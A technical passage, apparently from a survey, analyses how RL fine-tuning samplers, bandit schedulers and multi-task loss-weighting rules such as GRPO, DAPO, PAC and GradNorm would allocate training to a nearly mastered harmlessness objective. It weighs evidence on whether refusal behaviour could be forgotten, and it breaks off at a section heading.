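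Dynamic sampling does not by itself change the balance between objectives. Take a batch of 500 prompts, 100 of them harmful requests. Under plain GRPO, about 15 of the harmful requests and 397 of the other 400 prompts produce a gradient. With dynamic sampling, the full batch of 500 contains about 18 harmful requests and 482 other prompts. Harmful requests have an effective share of 3.6% in both cases, and dynamic sampling only makes this visible in the batch. The configuration file still lists 20%, which doesn't match the effective share unless the sampler preserves the ratio between tasks, as the one in Multi-Task GRPO does. The drop from 20% to 3.6% happens before any task-level bandit changes the sampling shares.

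An alternative would be to keep sampling responses to the same harmful request until the model has given both a safe and an unsafe one. Xu and Ding work out the cost. The first response is safe with probability $p$, and the model then needs $1/(1-p)$ further responses on average to produce an unsafe one. If the first response is unsafe, it needs $1/p$ further responses to produce a safe one. The expected total is

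$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This comes to 3 responses at $p = 0.5$, about 50 at $p = 0.98$ and about 1,000 at $p = 0.999$. Xu and Ding present the formula as the number of responses DAPO's method needs, but DAPO replaces a uniform group with a group for a different prompt. At $p = 0.98$, DAPO would need a similar number, about 54, to get one useful harmlessness group, because only one in every 6.7 groups of eight is mixed. When the batch also includes other kinds of prompts, however, DAPO never has to generate that many. It fills the empty places with whatever prompts pass the filter, mostly mathematics and code.

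*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO on similar grounds. Hard prompts and nearly solved prompts both tend to give uniform groups, so dynamic sampling biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. Its remedy is to generate more responses for harder prompts, which would do little for an objective at 98%.

Xu and Ding's method does not use groups. It keeps a running estimate $\hat v$ of the success rate on each prompt, generates one response, and uses $r - \hat v$ as the advantage. On a harmful request with $\hat v = 0.98$, a safe response gets +0.02 and an unsafe one −0.98, before the method rescales advantages across the batch. A mastered prompt therefore still contributes whenever the method samples it, but the method samples it less often, with a weight proportional to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$. This weight is 0.19 at a 98% success rate and 0.55 at 50%, so harmlessness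 in the running example would drop from a third of the prompts to about 15%. Across five mathematics competitions, the method averaged 63.8 against GRPO's 60.4 by majority vote over 32 answers, and scored about the same as GRPO on single answers. Xu and Ding did not test whether the model got worse at the prompts that the method sampled less often.

### Temporary and permanent filtering

DAPO's filter excludes a prompt only temporarily, because it checks the prompt again each time it comes up. A harmful request that got eight safe responses in one pass through the data can return to the batch in the next if some of the new responses are unsafe. The correction in the table above therefore still works if the run is long enough to revisit its prompts.

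*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026), a method for training models on mathematics, combines a temporary filter with a permanent one. A prompt enters the batch only if the model solves it in one to four of its eight attempts. A prompt outside that range can return later, unless the model solved it in more than 80% of attempts, in which case it is permanently removed from the training data. Zhang and Stratos chose this to avoid spending computation on prompts that were no longer informative.

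With eight attempts, "more than 80%" means seven or eight successes, and one such group is enough for the rule to remove a prompt. If a developer applied the rule to harmlessness, a request that the model handles safely 98% of the time would have a 99% chance of removal the first time it was drawn. The rule would also remove many requests that the model had not mastered. For example, a request that it handles safely only 80% of the time would have a 50% chance of removal on its first draw.

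After one pass, few harmful requests would be left, and the training data could no longer show whether the model was getting worse on the ones removed. Most of the remaining requests would be ones the model often fails on. Practising on these might also maintain its refusal of easier ones, but nobody has tested this on harmful requests.

Zhang and Stratos did not check whether the model forgot how to solve the removed prompts, but their benchmark results show no obvious harm within mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with their method averaged 63.0 on six benchmarks, against 61.8 with DAPO, and scored 93.2 on the easiest one, against 93.5. However, the run was short, at 50 rounds of 512 prompts. Practice on harder mathematics also maintains skill at easier mathematics, and it may not do the same for harmlessness.

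In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) argue on theoretical grounds against training only on prompts of middling difficulty, because the objective then "imposes no penalty" for getting worse at problems the model has already solved. Their own method favours middling prompts but draws at least a quarter of each batch from the full dataset to prevent this forgetting. They don't measure whether that works. Under GRPO, the protection would have to come from solved prompts that the model had already begun to get wrong again, because the others would still produce groups with uniform rewards.

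### The Countdown experiment

One small experiment directly tests what happens when a sampler avoids solved prompts. In *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Li trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on an arithmetic game where it must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The problems with three numbers are easier. The learning algorithm, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others in its group, so groups whose responses all earn the same reward give no reward gradient here either.

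Li compared three ways of choosing prompts over 100 training steps. The baseline sampled all problems throughout. A static schedule used only easy problems for the first half of training and all problems for the second. An adaptive sampler gave each problem a weight of

$$w = 0.05 + \hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is a running estimate of the model's success rate on it. A fully solved problem thus had a weight of 0.05, a sixth of the weight of a half-solved one.

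| Sampling | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.742 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| Easy first, then all | 0.768 | 0.373 | 0.562 |
| Adaptive, favouring half-solved problems | 0.549 | 0.248 | 0.393 |

Li concludes that the adaptive sampler stopped rehearsing easy problems and the model forgot them, while the static schedule kept them in the mixture to the end. If that is right, a floor of 0.05 was too low to prevent forgetting, even with a small reference penalty.

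The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. The experiment had one random seed and only 50 test problems, 24 of them easy. The results also do not show that easy problems suffered more than hard ones. Accuracy fell by 26% relative to the baseline on both kinds, which looks more like worse training in general than like selective forgetting. Nor did Li report how the adaptive run did on easy problems earlier in training, so the model may never have learned them as well as the baseline did. (Its overall accuracy still ended above the 0.306 from which reinforcement learning started.)

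The sampler may also have had little opportunity to undersample solved problems. Untried problems had a weight of 4, more than 13 times the maximum for any tried problem, so early training was close to uniform, as Li acknowledges. This makes it harder to attribute so large a drop to the weighting of solved problems. The experiment is a reason to test such samplers for forgetting, but it does not establish 0.05 as a dangerous level for harmlessness.

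### Larger studies of forgetting

Two larger studies from 2026 find that during reinforcement learning, models lose what they have mastered. Their conclusions differ somewhat on whether the missing gradient on mastered prompts causes this loss.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that combine images and text. They call a prompt mastered when every response in its group is correct. Under GRPO, validation accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, reaching about 190 of the some 500 it had solved at any point. Average accuracy can therefore stay flat while results on many individual prompts change.

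In a run that periodically brought back mastered prompts, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) produced a mix of right and wrong answers. Qin and colleagues describe this as partial regression, but chance could produce the same figure. A model with a steady success rate of 97% on a prompt would give at least one wrong answer in 22% of groups of eight answers. Some prompts probably looked mastered only because every answer in a group happened to be right.

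The controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues is more convincing. Starting from one checkpoint, the model reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. When the delayed prompts came back, the model was less likely to get all 16 attempts right than if it had reviewed them immediately, and the gap was wider for longer delays. Luck in the initial selection should affect both groups equally, so this is good evidence that the model drifts on mastered prompts while it isn't training on them and that practice slows the drift.

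They also found that reviewing mastered prompts, at about 2% of all prompts, raised the average on eight benchmarks by 3.8 points over GRPO and by 3.4 points over DAPO. If discarding uniform groups were a major cause of forgetting, the review should have helped DAPO more than GRPO. DAPO without the review also scored slightly higher than GRPO. Both results fit the calculation above, in which a mastered prompt has no reward gradient whether or not the filter removes it.

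*Endogenous Forgetting* measures how far a model's success rate on each held-out problem has fallen from the best rate it reached during training. In the largest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with GRPO, the best rates averaged 28.2 points above the starting level. By the end, the model had lost 17.5 of those points, for a net gain of 10.7. Losses in the other mathematics and coding runs were between 6 and 10 points.

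To find the cause, the researchers collected the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the model on them with supervised fine-tuning, one copy in the original order and another in random order. Training in the original order led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. Both copies learned from the same responses, so the difference comes from the order. In the original order, the kinds of problem and solution change as the model improves.

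The researchers then repeated the experiment with the responses from fully solved groups added back, so that mastered prompts did provide a training signal. If the missing signal were the main cause of forgetting, forgetting should have fallen sharply, but with training in the original order it fell by at most 0.8 points in any of the six combinations and rose slightly in some. This is the strongest evidence that the zero gradient isn't the main cause. However, the models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained to imitate stored answers, so the effect could still be larger in reinforcement learning.

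Forgetting also depends on the problems. It stayed small on the coding problems used for training but was substantial on the mathematics ones. Among held-out problems, it was worst on those the model had rarely solved before reinforcement learning began. In mathematics and code, the largest losses were on problems with an initial success rate of 10–25%. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that their review helped most on problems the starting model had solved at least occasionally but less than half the time.

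These patterns are somewhat reassuring about a model that was already 98% safe when reinforcement learning began, but less so about one that started at 20% and learned to be safe during the run. The second model's harmlessness would resemble the newly learned skills that the models in these studies lost most easily. Neither study tested harmful requests, so applying their results to safety assumes that models forget how to refuse dangerous requests in the same way they forget how to solve problems.

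## Bandit schedulers that divide training among tasks

Under a fixed mixture, a mastered objective keeps its sampling share even though few of its prompts still change the model. Some schedulers instead measure how strongly each task is currently changing the model and move prompts towards the tasks with the strongest effect, so a mastered objective loses sampling share.

These schedulers treat the choice of task as a bandit problem, as Graves and colleagues did for smaller networks. Each task, or each difficulty level within a task, is an arm, and its payoff is an estimate of how useful more training on it would be. The true usefulness is known only after the run ends, so every scheduler needs a substitute it can compute at each step. That substitute mostly determines what happens to a flat harmlessness score, though how the scheduler turns payoffs into sampling shares also matters.

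### Mean absolute advantage

In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a task's average absolute advantage as its payoff. The advantage scales each response's contribution to the gradient, so a task with large advantages can move the parameters further. Their scheduler, SEC, keeps a running average $Q$ of this payoff for each task and draws prompts from the task with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$.

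For pass/fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, Chen and colleagues derive an expected payoff of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest at 50%. At 98% the formula gives 0.28, but it assumes a very large group. With eight responses per prompt, 85% of groups at 98% success are uniform and contribute nothing. A group with one failure has a mean absolute advantage of 0.66, and one with two failures 0.87. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

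$$0.139 \times 0.66 + 0.010 \times 0.87 + \dots \approx 0.10$$

The same calculation gives 0.93 at 50% success and 0.90 at 40%. In the running example, code and mathematics therefore have about nine times the payoff of harmlessness.

The temperature $\tau$ determines how much this matters. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the model and the task. The table shows the share of prompts that harmlessness would get if mathematics stayed at 40% and code at 50%.

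| Safe responses | Payoff | Share at τ = 1.0 | Share at τ = 0.4 | Share at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.10 | 18% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.42 | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 28% | 21% | 13% |

The rule gives harmlessness more prompts as it declines, whether slowly or suddenly, but harmlessness does not regain its original third even at 80%. Uniform groups reduce its training in two ways, by lowering its payoff and by giving no gradient. At $\tau = 0.4$, harmlessness has 6% of the prompts but only about 1% of those that change the model.

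These shares are probably too low for harmlessness, because they were calculated using a success rate of 40% for every mathematics prompt. Real prompts vary, and many produce uniform groups. Yu and colleagues measured payoffs between 0.33 and 0.43 for mathematics during a training run. If mathematics and code had payoffs of 0.35 and 0.32, harmlessness would get about 13% at $\tau = 0.2$ rather than 0.8%.

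The result also depends on whether the trainer discards uniform groups before or after the scheduler computes its payoffs. If it discards them first, the average over the remaining groups is 0.68 at 98% success and 0.94 at 50%, so most of the difference in payoff disappears.

Chen and colleagues tested SEC by training a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of three kinds of puzzle, each with three difficulty levels. On puzzles harder than those in training, accuracy under SEC was 31% for one kind of logic puzzle and 33% for a pattern-finding task, compared with 25% for both under random sampling. On an arithmetic game, accuracy on the harder puzzles collapsed midway through training under random sampling but stayed stable under SEC. An advantage-based bandit can therefore balance tasks better than an equal split. However, the reported accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint, which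 would hide a late decline, and no task started near its maximum accuracy.

### Exploration bonuses and floors

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, use the same payoff, averaged over the last 300 responses from each task, and add a bonus for tasks that the scheduler has rarely sampled:

$$\text{score}_j = \hat{L}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(n_{\text{total}}+1)}{n_j+1}}$$

Here $\hat L_j$ is the mean absolute advantage on task $j$, $n_j$ is the number of samples drawn from it, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number drawn from all tasks. The scheduler then samples with a temperature of 0.1.

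The bonus gives a rarely sampled task only a little protection. After 12,800 samples, a task with 100 of them has a bonus of 0.43, and a task with 4,000 has a bonus of 0.07. This difference of 0.36 offsets less than half of the payoff gap between harmlessness and the other two objectives. At such a low temperature, the remaining gap is enough to keep harmlessness at around 1% of the prompts.

One result in Wang and colleagues' experiments resembles the feared pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 sets of logic problems, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. The average test reward was higher with DUMP (1.17) than without it (0.90), but on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it was lower with DUMP (1.70) than without it (1.94). If all the answers were readable, the LogiQA rewards correspond to 91% correct with DUMP and 98% without it.

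The reward did not fall on another set near its maximum, the easiest "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the model has to work out who is lying. It was 2.00 with or without DUMP. Harder versions of these puzzles were also in the mixture and may have kept the model practicing the skill, while LogiQA had no harder version. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often DUMP sampled LogiQA or how much the LogiQA score varies between runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

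A guaranteed minimum share of the choices keeps a task in training more dependably than an exploration bonus does. *HarnessBandit* (Wei, Tu and colleagues, 2026) schedules training across six harnesses, the software layers that connect a model to its tools. Its bonus shrinks with the number of visits but does not grow over time, and Wei, Tu and colleagues point out that an arm the scheduler no longer draws "keeps a frozen bonus and cannot rescue itself". They therefore spread 15% of the choices evenly over all arms. With three objectives, this would guarantee harmlessness 5% of the choices.

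Half of their payoff measures transfer, meaning how closely one harness's gradient matches the direction of recent gradients from the others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to domains such as mathematics and programming, and reports that schedulers using advantages alone train too much on dominant domains when the data are unevenly divided. Adding transfer makes sense when tasks share a skill, but it might work against harmlessness, a possibility neither paper tests. If the updates that preserve refusals point away from those that improve mathematics, harmlessness would score low on transfer as well as on advantage, just when it most needs training.

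### How PAC combines advantages with progress

Yu and colleagues object that large advantages need not lead to improvement. The updates from different responses can cancel out, so the mean absolute advantage limits how large a task's update can be without showing that the update is large or useful. (Wang and colleagues' proof treats it as a lower limit, but the triangle inequality supports only an upper one.) PAC, published in August 2026, therefore multiplies the advantage term by a measure of recent progress:

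$$u_i = (1 + s_i)\,a_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j |k_j| + \epsilon}$$

Here $a_i$ is the mean absolute advantage on task $i$ over the last 16 training steps, and $k_i$ is the slope of a line fitted to the task's mean reward over the same steps. Dividing by the sum of the absolute slopes puts $s_i$ between −1 and 1. A task whose mean reward is flat has a factor of 1, so its payoff equals its advantage term.

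PAC then uses Thompson sampling, which represents the estimate of each task's usefulness as a normal distribution. For every prompt in the batch, the scheduler draws one random value from each task's distribution and picks the task with the highest value. After the training step, it moves each mean towards the new payoff, giving more weight to tasks that supplied more prompts. It also adds 0.02 to every variance, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. If a task goes unsampled, its distribution keeps widening until one of its draws is the highest. For the first 50 steps, the scheduler samples all tasks equally.

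This means PAC cuts a mastered task's share of the prompts less than its payoff formula suggests. When tasks get equal shares, the standard deviation of the belief about each task settles at about 0.39, which is larger than most differences between the payoffs that Yu and colleagues measured. Late in their run, a logic task with an advantage term of 0.15 still got a quarter of the prompts, although mathematics and code were at 0.30 or more. By a rough calculation with the same settings, harmlessness with an advantage term of 0.10 would get about 20% of the prompts alongside those tasks, but about 3% against the higher payoffs of the running example, where mathematics and code are both improving.

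### What PAC would do if harmlessness declined

PAC's slope is signed, so a falling score reduces the payoff. But a fall also produces more groups with both safe and unsafe responses, which raises the advantage term. Suppose that over each 16-step window the harmlessness score falls by three points, while mathematics rises by two and code by one. The absolute slopes add up to six points, so $s$ for harmlessness is −0.5 and its payoff is half its advantage term.

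| Harmlessness | Advantage term | Progress factor | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, flat | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 97%, falling | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 95%, falling | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 90%, falling | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 90%, no longer falling | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

At first the decline lowers the payoff for harmlessness, just when harmlessness most needs training. The payoff returns to its starting level once the score is just under 96%, and then keeps rising. When the score stops falling, the penalty disappears and the payoff is four times what it was at 98%. Harmlessness would then rank first if the payoffs for mathematics and code were about 0.3, as in Yu and colleagues' run. With payoffs near those of the running example, it would get more prompts than before, but still well under a third of the total.

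A slow decline does not trigger the initial penalty. If harmlessness loses three points over 6,250 steps, it loses less than a hundredth of a point in any 16-step window, and the fitted slope is almost entirely noise. The advantage term still rises as failures accumulate, so PAC should handle slow declines better than rules based only on learning progress, which barely respond to them.

PAC's worst case is when harmlessness declines while every other task is flat. Then $s = -1$ and the payoff is zero, however large the advantages are. This would rarely last, because noise gives the other tasks nonzero slopes. Until it ended, only the width of the belief would keep harmlessness in the batch.

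All of this is derived from PAC's formulas, not measured. The derivation assumes a pass/fail reward and a classifier that recognises unsafe responses. Yu and colleagues did not test PAC on safety, which they leave to future work.

### PAC's results and ablations

Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics, code and knights-and-knaves puzzles, and averaged each result over three runs. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The overall average also includes two mathematics competitions and weights mathematics, code and logic equally.

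| Scheduler, 7-billion-parameter model | MATH500 | Code | Logic | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.640 | 0.435 |
| SEC | 0.535 | 0.214 | 0.851 | 0.472 |
| DUMP | 0.745 | 0.208 | 0.873 | 0.487 |
| PAC | 0.734 | 0.218 | 0.888 | 0.517 |

PAC had the best average, and it also came first with a 32-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.600 against 0.589 for DUMP. With the smaller model, nearly all of its gain over random sampling was in logic. Its mean over the three mathematics tests was 0.446, against 0.450 for random sampling, even though mathematics got only about a fifth of the prompts between steps 50 and 200. This temporary cut did no visible damage to mathematics, which was still improving.

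In one ablation, Yu and colleagues removed the progress factor from PAC, and its score on MATH500 fell from 0.734 to 0.535. They say this happened because a payoff based on advantages alone kept the scheduler training on the logic puzzles after their reward had saturated, which left less training for mathematics. If so, such a rule can give too much training to a nearly mastered objective. They describe the opposite problem in another ablation, which kept PAC's payoff but replaced Thompson sampling with Boltzmann sampling. Logic accuracy fell from 0.888 to 0.837, and they say the logic task's share of training collapsed once mathematics and code had higher payoffs.

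The published numbers support neither explanation well. Yu and colleagues do not report sampling shares for either ablation. DUMP also relies on advantages and did better than random sampling on MATH500. SEC itself scored 0.820 with the larger model, compared with 0.648 for random sampling. PAC without the progress factor has exactly the same scores as SEC on every benchmark, although it is described as using Thompson sampling, which SEC does not use. Both sets of scores may come from the same runs, in which case the ablation changes both the payoff and the sampler.

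PAC's own training record also suggests that shrinking advantages, rather than progress, were the main reason the logic task's share of training fell from about 60% to 25%. Over the run, the task's advantage term dropped from 0.60 to 0.15, while its average progress value never fell below that of mathematics or code. A rule without the progress factor would have responded to the shrinking advantages too.

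The supposed collapse under Boltzmann sampling has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues' formula for this version has a temperature of 1, which is too high for payoffs of this size to leave any task with almost no prompts. With the late payoffs from PAC's run, the formula would give logic about 30% of the prompts, more than PAC gave it. The Boltzmann run may have had different payoffs, or its code may have used a lower temperature. Either way, these ablations are poor evidence about how a mastered task loses its share.

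### Accuracy gains and fixed scores

Other recent schedulers use changes in accuracy and leave advantages out. Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders of Thought*, published in September, train small models to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Their arms are difficulty levels, and the payoff is

$$r = \text{Acc} - \overline{\text{Acc}}$$

the current validation accuracy minus its moving average. They build on Matiisen and colleagues' bandit but drop the absolute value, so a level that the model is forgetting ranks below one that is flat.

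A lasting loss also lowers the payoff only temporarily. If harmlessness fell from 98% to 95% and stayed there, its payoff would be −0.03 at first and return to zero as the moving average caught up. The scheduler would then treat a model that is safe 95% of the time exactly like one that is safe 98% of the time. A payoff based on advantages would remain more than twice as high at 95% as at 98%. Liu and colleagues report faster learning and higher final accuracy than with random sampling, but only on mathematics and multi-step question answering.

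In a small test of the absolute version, a Stanford student project trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on the same arithmetic game that Li used, with separate arms for problems with two, three and four numbers. The bandit followed the absolute gap between a fast and a slow average of each level's success rate, and spread 10% of the prompts evenly across the levels as a floor. The model ended at 100% on two-number problems, compared with 99.6% under equal sampling. When a second version cut the floor for the easiest level to 1.7%, the model still reached 99.3%.

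This is better than Li's result, where accuracy on easy problems fell sharply. But each schedule was run only once and tested on only 50 problems per level, and the harder problems use the same arithmetic as the easier ones. The clearest loss was on five-number problems. These were not part of training, so they were not one of the bandit's arms and it could not respond to the decline. Under the second version, the share of these problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 25.8% at step 160 to 2.2% at step 200.

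The score in *Beyond Solvability*, from August 2026, cannot respond to later declines at all, because the developer computes it before the main run. The method trains briefly on about 3% of the prompts, measures accuracy on every prompt before and after, and turns the resulting score $s$ into a sampling weight:

$$w = \max(s^{0.3},\, 0.05)$$

The exponent greatly reduces the differences between scores. In the earlier example, a mathematics prompt scored 150 times as high as a harmlessness prompt that had gained one point, but its weight is only 4.5 times as large. A harmlessness prompt with no gain gets the floor of 0.05, about a seventh of the mathematics prompt's weight. A prompt the model is already forgetting in the trial run gets the same floor.

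Within mathematics, leaving such prompts out did little harm on average. A model trained only on the 41% of problems classed as learnable, which excludes mastered and forgotten ones, needed 3.6 times fewer steps to match the final accuracy of training on all the problems. *Beyond Solvability* also multiplies its weights by those of online schedulers. The online scheduler could then raise the weight of a harmful request that the model starts to get wrong, but the low starting weight would still keep the combined weight down. Without an online scheduler, a request that the model had mastered in the trial run would keep its floor weight throughout training, even if the model later stopped refusing it.

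## Loss and gradient balancing across tasks

Bandit schedulers change which prompts the model trains on. An older group of methods, mostly from computer vision, keeps the data fixed and changes how much each task's loss counts. Typically, one network predicts several things from the same photograph, such as the distance and object type at each pixel. Without correction, one task can dominate the updates while another hardly improves.

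These methods differ in how they weight a task that improves slowly. GradNorm and Dynamic Weight Average raise its weight so that it can catch up, whereas a progress-driven curriculum would lower it. Other rules set weights by current performance instead of speed, but one gives more weight to tasks the model does badly on and another to tasks it does well on. A harmlessness objective whose score has stopped improving can therefore get almost no weight or nearly all of it, depending on the method.

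All of these rules need a loss. The GRPO loss does not separate failing tasks from mastered ones, so the calculations below use each objective's failure rate instead: 0.60 for mathematics, 0.50 for code and 0.02 for harmlessness.

### Rules that help slow learners

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, compare each task's current loss with its loss at the start of training, and divide by the average of this ratio over all $N$ tasks:

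$$r_i = \frac{L_i(t)/L_i(0)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j L_j(t)/L_j(0)}$$

A task that has improved less than the others has an $r_i$ above 1. The rule sets the target size of each task's weighted gradient to $\bar{G}\, r_i^{\alpha}$, where $\bar{G}$ is the average gradient size and $\alpha$ determines how strongly the rule favours slow tasks. After each step, the algorithm moves the task weights towards values that would produce these sizes. The best $\alpha$ for photographs of rooms was about 1.5.

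Because each loss is compared with its starting value, the target gradient for harmlessness depends on when the model learned it. Suppose mathematics started the run at 20% and code at 30%, and their loss ratios are now 0.75 and 0.71. If the model was already 98% safe at the start, harmlessness has a ratio of 1, and its target gradient is about 1.5 times that of mathematics. If its unweighted gradient is a tenth as large as theirs, harmlessness needs 89% of the total weight to reach that target. But if the model was 20% safe at the start and reached 98% during the run, the ratio is 0.025 and the target is 0.6% of the one for mathematics.

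GradNorm has a known problem with tasks that cannot improve. In a test on pictures of faces, the network quickly settled on always giving the most common answer for glasses and head pose, and never got better at either. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that GradNorm would tend to keep raising the weights of such tasks. They suggest detecting these tasks during training and excluding them from its weight updates.

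Dynamic Weight Average (DWA) is simpler because it needs no gradients. Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, use only each task's last two losses:

$$\lambda_k(t) = \frac{K\, e^{w_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{w_i/T}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{L_k(t-1)}{L_k(t-2)}$$

$K$ is the number of tasks, and each loss is averaged over one epoch, or pass through the data. The temperature $T$ was originally set to 2, and *M2H* (2025), a model that estimates depth and other scene properties from a single image, still uses that value.

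Suppose that over one epoch mathematics rises from 40% to 48% and code from 50% to 54%, while harmlessness stays at 98%. The ratios of new to old error rate are 0.87, 0.92 and 1, and harmlessness gets 34.5% of the weight, barely more than its original third. At this temperature, a flat task among three cannot get more than about 45% unless another task is getting worse.

DWA reacts much more strongly to a sudden decline. If harmlessness drops to 95% in one epoch, its failure rate is 2.5 times that of the previous epoch, and its share of the weight jumps to 53%. The learning-progress rules treat the same drop as a small change. But if harmlessness then stays at 95%, the ratio of successive failure rates returns to 1 after one epoch, and the share returns to about a third. If the decline takes 20 epochs, the share never rises much above 35%. Failure rates this low are also noisy. With 100 harmful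 prompts per epoch, a chance rise from two failures to four would double the ratio.

*FAR-AMTN* (2026), a paper on recognising facial attributes, argues that DWA gives easy tasks higher weights even though their losses are already small and improving them adds little overall. Under DWA's formula, this happens once an easy task's loss has levelled off. The paper's own rule therefore takes into account the size of the loss as well as how fast it falls.

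### Rules that use the level of performance

Dynamic Task Prioritization ignores speed altogether. Guo, Haque and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*, weight each task by

$$w_i = -(1-\kappa_i)^{\gamma_i}\,\log \kappa_i$$

where $\kappa_i$ is a running average of a score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, and a larger $\gamma_i$ reduces the weight of easy tasks further. They argue that a model with equal weights keeps refining tasks it has already mastered, and that this "wastes valuable resources". One of their examples is a task at 99% accuracy, which should count for less when the other task is harder.

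With $\gamma = 1$, the weights are 0.55 for mathematics, 0.35 for code and 0.0004 for harmlessness, which leaves harmlessness with about 0.05% of the total. Its share does rise as it declines, but only to 0.3% at 95% safe and 5% at 80%. The method also reduces the weight of easy examples within each task, so an easy harmful request loses influence twice. (Multi-Task GRPO also favours tasks on which the model does badly.)

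Uncertainty weighting has the opposite effect. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, treat each task's errors as noise of size $\sigma_i$, which the network learns along with everything else. For tasks that predict a number, the total loss is

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{1}{2\sigma_i^2} L_i + \log \sigma_i \right)$$

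A noisy task gets a low weight, and the logarithm stops the network from making every $\sigma_i$ very large. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$, which makes the weight $1/(2L_i)$. The classification version leads to the same weight. The weights are then 25 for harmlessness, 1 for code and 0.83 for mathematics, so harmlessness gets 93% of the total. If harmlessness falls to 95%, its weight drops from 25 to 10, so the rule puts less weight on harmlessness when the model becomes less safe.

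Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020) point out this disagreement between the two rules in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, a survey of vision methods. They suggest that uncertainty weighting suits tasks with noisy labels, and that prioritising difficult tasks makes more sense when the labels are clean. This is of limited help with harmlessness, because a 2% failure rate could come from unsafe responses or from classifier mistakes, and the loss alone does not distinguish them.

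### Methods that try to improve every task

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, use the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to find an update that reduces all the losses together. At each step it solves

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of task $i$. If the shortest combined gradient is not zero, a small enough step along it reduces every loss. If it is zero, no direction does so to a first approximation, and the shared parameters stop changing. *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning* (2024) shows that, with two tasks, the one with the smaller gradient gets the larger weight. When the gradients are perpendicular, each weight is proportional to one over the squared size of the gradient. A harmlessness gradient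 a tenth as large as the other two would then get 98% of the weight, and mathematics would get 1%.

Under MGDA, a finished task can thus hold back the rest. *GDOD* (2023) describes a case with one task near its optimum and another far from it. MGDA may reject a step that would greatly improve the second task without affecting the first, because it limits progress on one task to what is possible on the other. In GRPO, this could block the update for a whole batch. With 100 harmful prompts per batch, eight responses each and a model that is 99.9% safe, about 45% of batches contain no unsafe response. Without a reference penalty, the harmlessness gradient on those batches is exactly zero, so the minimum-norm combination of gradients is also zero and MGDA makes no update. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, address a wider problem, which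 is that MGDA can stop at a point that serves one objective well and neglects others. Their method chooses a balanced update close to the average gradient, so that training keeps reducing the average loss.

*FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) aims for the same proportional improvement on every task, so reducing a loss from 0.60 to 0.54 counts as much as reducing one from 0.020 to 0.018. The weight of task $i$ is proportional to $z_i/L_i$, where the priorities $z_i$ add up to 1. After each step, the algorithm compares the changes in the logarithms of the losses. It raises the priority of tasks that improved less than average and lowers that of tasks that improved more, while pulling all priorities slightly back towards equality. Unlike MGDA, it doesn't compute a separate gradient for each task, which takes a lot of computation for large models. In the running example, equal priorities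 already give harmlessness 93% of the weight because its loss is so small. The algorithm then raises its priority further because its score is flat.

### How the rules treat harmlessness at its ceiling

The table lists the share each method gives to a harmlessness score that is flat at 98%. An equal split would give it 33%. The GradNorm and MGDA figures assume that the unweighted harmlessness gradient is a tenth as large as the others, and the MGDA figure also assumes that the gradients are perpendicular.

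| Rule | Share of weight | Effect on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, model safe from the start | 89% | Over-weights it |
| GradNorm, model became safe during the run | 3% | Starves it |
| Dynamic Weight Average | 34.5% | Nearly ignores the plateau |
| Dynamic Task Prioritization | 0.05% | Starves it |
| Uncertainty weighting | 93% | Over-weights it |
| MGDA | 98% | Over-weights it |
| FAMO | 93% or more | Over-weights it |

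### The cost of over-weighting a finished task

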